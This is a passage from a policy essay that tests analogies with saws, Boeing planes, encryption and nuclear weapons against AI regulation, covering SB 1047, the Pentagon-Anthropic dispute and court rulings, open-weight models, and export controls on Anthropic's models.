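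Jeremy Howard, who later criticized Anthropic's hidden limits on Fable, opposed the bill. In a passage that Willison (2024) quotes, he argued that a model's creator can't ensure that nobody uses the model to do harm, any more than the developer of a "web browser, calculator, or word processor" could. If the law made creators liable, he wrote, only "big businesses with well funded legal teams" could build such tools. He wanted the law to regulate how people use AI in high-risk areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure.

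Howard is right that no developer can guarantee harmless use. The maker of a word processor can't stop a blackmailer from typing a letter. That is a reason not to require a guarantee, but the final bill required only reasonable care. Courts treat makers of physical tools similarly. The maker of a meat grinder may have to warn customers about removing the guard without having to prevent every removal.

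The comparison also leaves out how much harm each tool makes possible. A word processor adds almost nothing to what a terrorist could do with a pen, so its developer has little to test for. SB 1047's supporters thought future models might add a great deal. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, pointed out that the large AI companies had already promised to do this kind of testing.

The safeguards at issue were duties on developers that would have protected third parties. Howard wanted to replace them with rules on use, rather than lift them only for skilled users. Rules on use work well when the user is easy to find and has something to lose. A regulator can inspect, fine or close a hospital that uses AI to read scans. But someone trying to make a biological weapon is already breaking the law and won't apply for a permit. A rule on use can only threaten that person with punishment, while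 a rule on the developer might prevent the attempt from succeeding.

His worry about big business was more serious. Few small companies could spend $100 million on training a model, so the bill would rarely have covered a model they built themselves. But many small companies adapt large open-weight models that others have trained. If the risk of a lawsuit had persuaded developers to stop publishing those models, small companies would have had fewer models to adapt.

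Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His objection was close to Howard's view: the bill singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings. A year later, however, he signed SB 53, which also regulates developers. Since January 2026, it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers.

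New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster reports that Illinois will also require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

These laws mostly require companies to say what they are doing about severe risks and to report failures. That goes further than Howard's advice to leave developers alone, but it doesn't require developers to ensure that nobody misuses a model. Makers of physical tools already have a similar reporting duty, since a company that learns its saw has a dangerous defect must tell the CPSC. So the comparison with physical tools gives some support to these state laws, even if it counts against strict liability.

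### The Pentagon's comparison with Boeing

In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million. The military used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, according to Security Management's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*. The contract barred the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which attack without a human decision.

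In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports that officials were demanding that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes." Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave the company until February 27 to agree.

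At that meeting, according to CBS News' *Hegseth demands full military access to Anthropic's AI model Claude*, Hegseth told Amodei that when the government buys planes from Boeing, the company has no say in how the Pentagon uses them, and that the same should be true of Claude.

The comparison is right about missions. Nobody would want Boeing to approve each flight, and a supplier that could ground a plane halfway to its target would be dangerous. But a planemaker does tell the buyer the plane's safety limits, such as the speed above which its wings could be damaged. Anthropic's limit on weapons was partly this kind of advice. Amodei wrote that today's AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons," though he accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defense.

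However, the air force can decide whether to follow advice in a flight manual, and Anthropic's contract removed that choice. The Boeing comparison is therefore a better argument for a clear warning from Anthropic than for a ban.

The blade-guard analogy is less useful for the limit on surveillance, because Anthropic objected to the use itself rather than to how well Claude would perform. Amodei called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, and a model that was better at it would make the problem worse. A closer physical comparison is a camera maker that won't sell its cameras for spying on a whole town. Companies can usually turn down business they find objectionable, but the customer can buy elsewhere.

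Others in the dispute thought AI was unlike ordinary equipment. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) pointed out that the possible military uses of AI keep changing, unlike those of a gun or a jet engine. A source in Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* said that the companies don't fully understand how their models will respond in some situations, and that this is harder to find out than whether a metal can withstand a certain heat. The source asked whether even a one-in-a-million chance of something unpredictable might be too catastrophic to accept.

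That depends partly on how often the model makes a decision. Suppose a network of autonomous weapons decides 10,000 times a day whether to fire. If one decision in a million is a terrible mistake, the network will make such a mistake about every 100 days. A planemaker can also make a rare and fatal error, but engineers know much more about how metal fails than about how models fail.

### Lawful authority and skill

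The department wanted the limits lifted because it had lawful authority, which is a different ground from having skilled staff. A police officer may drive through a red light in an emergency because the law allows it. The officer also takes a driving course, because legal permission doesn't make the junction any safer. Someone who passes the same course as a hobby still has to stop at the light.

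After an early court decision in the government's favor, Todd Blanche, by then the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as quoted by MeriTalk. Emil Michael, the department's research chief, told DefenseScoop, "We want guardrails," but said that suppliers wouldn't set the rules.

Skill came up mainly on Anthropic's side. Amodei wrote that autonomous weapons can't be relied on to show the judgment that "highly trained, professional troops exhibit every day". A woodworker's skill can partly replace a blade guard because the woodworker is present at every cut. A fully autonomous weapon takes the trained soldier out of the decision, so the soldier's skill can't replace the safeguard. The military's skill at testing weapons could still help by showing how often a system fails and under what conditions.

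An analyst's skill makes surveillance more dangerous for the people being watched, because an expert can follow more people and infer more about each of them than a beginner can.

Lawful authority is a better argument than skill, because somebody has to decide how the military operates, and voters can remove a president but not Amodei. A senior official told Axios that Anthropic's limits left a considerable gray area, and that the Pentagon couldn't negotiate each use with the company or have Claude unexpectedly block one. A commander who has planned an operation around a model also needs it to work, because soldiers may be in danger if it stops. A safeguard meant to protect third parties can therefore put some of them at risk.

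A rule that allows "all lawful purposes" can allow uses that harm people who never agreed to them. Sean Parnell, the department's chief spokesman, wrote that the military had "no interest" in mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ClickOrlando (2026). Amodei replied that such surveillance, where it is legal, is legal only because the law hasn't caught up with AI. For example, US agencies have bought Americans' location records from data brokers without a warrant. A model could read through millions of these records, which no person could do.

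If the department really didn't want to do either thing, the limits would have made little difference to it, apart from disputes over the gray area. Anthropic said its discussions about the limits didn't relate to any current operation. But officials say that an Anthropic executive asked Palantir, the contractor through which the military used Claude, whether the model had played a part in the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and that the executive seemed to disapprove. Anthropic denies discussing specific operations with the department, or with Palantir beyond routine technical matters.

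The department's own policy would have replaced Anthropic's limits. Congress hasn't passed a law on how the military may use AI, and the department can change its policy on autonomous weapons at any time. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor quoted by Security Management, thought Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had set rules. A law would also have addressed the department's complaint, because elected officials would have set the limits.

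Lifting the limits would have directly affected only one customer. Anthropic would have kept its rules for everyone else, and nobody could have downloaded a less restricted Claude. But the department was also negotiating with three other companies, and one official admitted to Axios that the fight was a useful way to set the tone for those talks. A source said xAI had already accepted "all lawful use".

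Changing a contract also isn't enough, because some of Claude's limits come from its training. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court noted Claude had more than once declined government users' requests. Even if a department wins the right to every lawful use, the model may still refuse some of them. OpenAI, Google and xAI had already lifted their ordinary safeguards for the military's unclassified work.

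### What the courts decided

Anthropic refused the demand on February 26. The government could have ended the contract and bought from someone else, but it went further. President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk under two laws. He also banned defense contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

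Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in March and again on August 27. In her August order, she called the government's evidence for its actions "slim". Kelley (2026) reports in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* that Lin considered the designation "unlawful retaliation". Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors.

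In April, the appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to suspend the designation made under the other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, while the case went on. The judges compared "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

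On September 25 the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 law covers the risk that someone might "manipulate" a product to deny its function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority thought this didn't require a bad motive, because what mattered was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." Anthropic said it had no remote "kill switch", but the judges replied that it shapes Claude's behavior whenever it trains a new version, and that the department can't use models "trapped in amber".

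This reasoning depends on a difference between Claude and a plane. After Boeing delivers a plane, the air force flies it for decades, although its software needs updates. But a customer for AI models expects a better one every few months, and the supplier decides how each one behaves. So Hegseth's comparison shows how the department wanted Anthropic to act, while the ruling is based on Anthropic keeping more control than an ordinary equipment maker does.

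The majority also rejected the claim that the government had punished Anthropic for its views on AI safety. The judges said Anthropic lost the business because it refused an essential contract term. They wrote that "it is the President and the Secretary of War who must determine" how to balance the risks. They had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions, and they didn't decide whether its limits were wise.

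Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the law as covering deliberate subversion and deception, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits the government dislikes. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between accepting the Secretary's demands and being declared a national security threat.

Henderson's objection is strong because authority over the military isn't the same as authority over its suppliers. The department has a good claim to decide which models it uses and to reject one that comes with unwelcome limits. It needs a further reason to label the supplier a security risk, especially when the supplier stated its limits in the contract. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supports the department, accepts part of this. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he writes that a company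 may "criticize the government and decline its business", but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a critical supplier keeps control over lawful uses.

The rulings don't formally conflict, because the two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that the designation has cost it billions of dollars in business. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed similar rulings in three major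 cases since 2018. The court had apparently not announced a decision by early December, so the designation remained in force.

### Open-weight models

The Pentagon's complaint that a supplier can change its model doesn't apply to an open-weight model the Pentagon has already downloaded. For a customer that cares most about control, an open-weight model is therefore more like a Boeing plane than Claude is.

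American companies also like this independence, and many get it from Chinese models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on this trend. The Record covered the report in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. The chairs' examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the company behind the coding tool Cursor. They accept that the models are cheap, easy to customize and good, but they call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and want the United States to build up its own open models.

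The chairs object to the models because of where they come from, not because anyone can download and alter them. This is like banning a foreign saw because you don't trust the factory, and replacing it with an American saw whose guard comes off just as easily. That may be sensible if the chairs are worried about hidden flaws or about depending on a rival country. But it does nothing about misuse, because people can alter American open-weight models too.

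The proposed ban would also do little to prevent misuse, because it would bind federal contractors, who mostly have honest uses for the models, and not the attackers the NCSC found using cheap open models that autumn. It might even hurt a contractor that, like Hugging Face, needed a Chinese model in an emergency because American ones refused its requests.

People who defend open-weight models as ordinary tools also have to answer the question about reach. Independence from a provider is a good reason for a hospital or a small business to run its own model, but it doesn't by itself justify publishing the weights for everyone.

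### When the comparison is with a weapon

In June 2026 the US government used export controls against Anthropic's newest models. An order took Fable offline on June 12, and the Bundesbank interview described an instruction to block the rest of the world from the latest versions of Mythos 5. Fable was in use again by August.

Governments mainly use export controls for munitions and for goods with both civil and military uses, so applying them to a chatbot treats it somewhat like a weapon. People who want strict safeguards may find this comparison as natural as Hartford found his comparison with a knife and a lighter, but it needs the same test.

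The United States made a similar comparison in the early 1990s, when its regulations classed strong encryption software as a munition. Supporters of one program, PGP, printed its code in a book, which they could legally export, and people abroad scanned the pages. Encryption also protected far more people than it endangered, since banks and shops needed it to do business online. The government moved most commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996 and relaxed the remaining rules a few years later.

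Fable resembles encryption because most of its foreign users are presumably honest and some of them defend computer networks. But Anthropic keeps the weights, so nobody can print Fable in a book, and an export control on it is much easier to enforce. The models are also more like weapons than encryption was, since they can find ways into other people's computers. A munitions comparison therefore partly fits their hacking abilities, but barely fits their ability to summarize a contract or correct an essay.

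Blocking the rest of the world also sorts users by country, and country is a poor guide to who is dangerous. The block stops a hospital in Lyon that wants to fix its software but not a thief in Ohio. It makes more sense if the government is mainly worried about foreign armies and spies, or wants to keep an American lead. But keeping a lead is a strategic aim, and officials who call it safety should say whom the rule protects and from what.

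The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons has attracted more research. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. Several compare advanced computer chips to the uranium and plutonium in a bomb, because a government that controls a scarce ingredient can limit who makes the final product. Critics reply that nuclear weapons have a narrow military purpose while AI has uses throughout the economy, that AI is digital and hard to detect, and that private companies do much of the development.

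Hatz argues that the comparison can be useful despite these differences. It gives people words for describing rivalry between states, makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss, and can show what won't work. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under international control. The Soviet Union rejected it, and one study in the review concludes that the Soviets saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The same study warns that rivals won't accept AI rules that lock in one country's lead. It would be reasonable to consider that warning before cutting off foreign users.

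This is a good defense of using analogies to find ideas and warnings. It doesn't justify copying a rule directly from one technology to another, and Hatz says doing so would require a much closer similarity. The blade-guard argument copies a permission from saws to AI models, and an export ban on Fable copies a prohibition from weapons. In both cases, the advocate has to show that the reason for the original rule also applies to the model.

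A ban on all foreign users is stricter than even the rules for weapons. American companies export arms every year under licenses, which usually name the buyer and the purpose and forbid resale without permission. If Fable's hacking abilities are like a munition, the comparison supports licensing a foreign hospital's security team to use them, with checks on who they are and what they do. It doesn't justify stopping the hospital's other staff from using the model for tasks like translating a letter.
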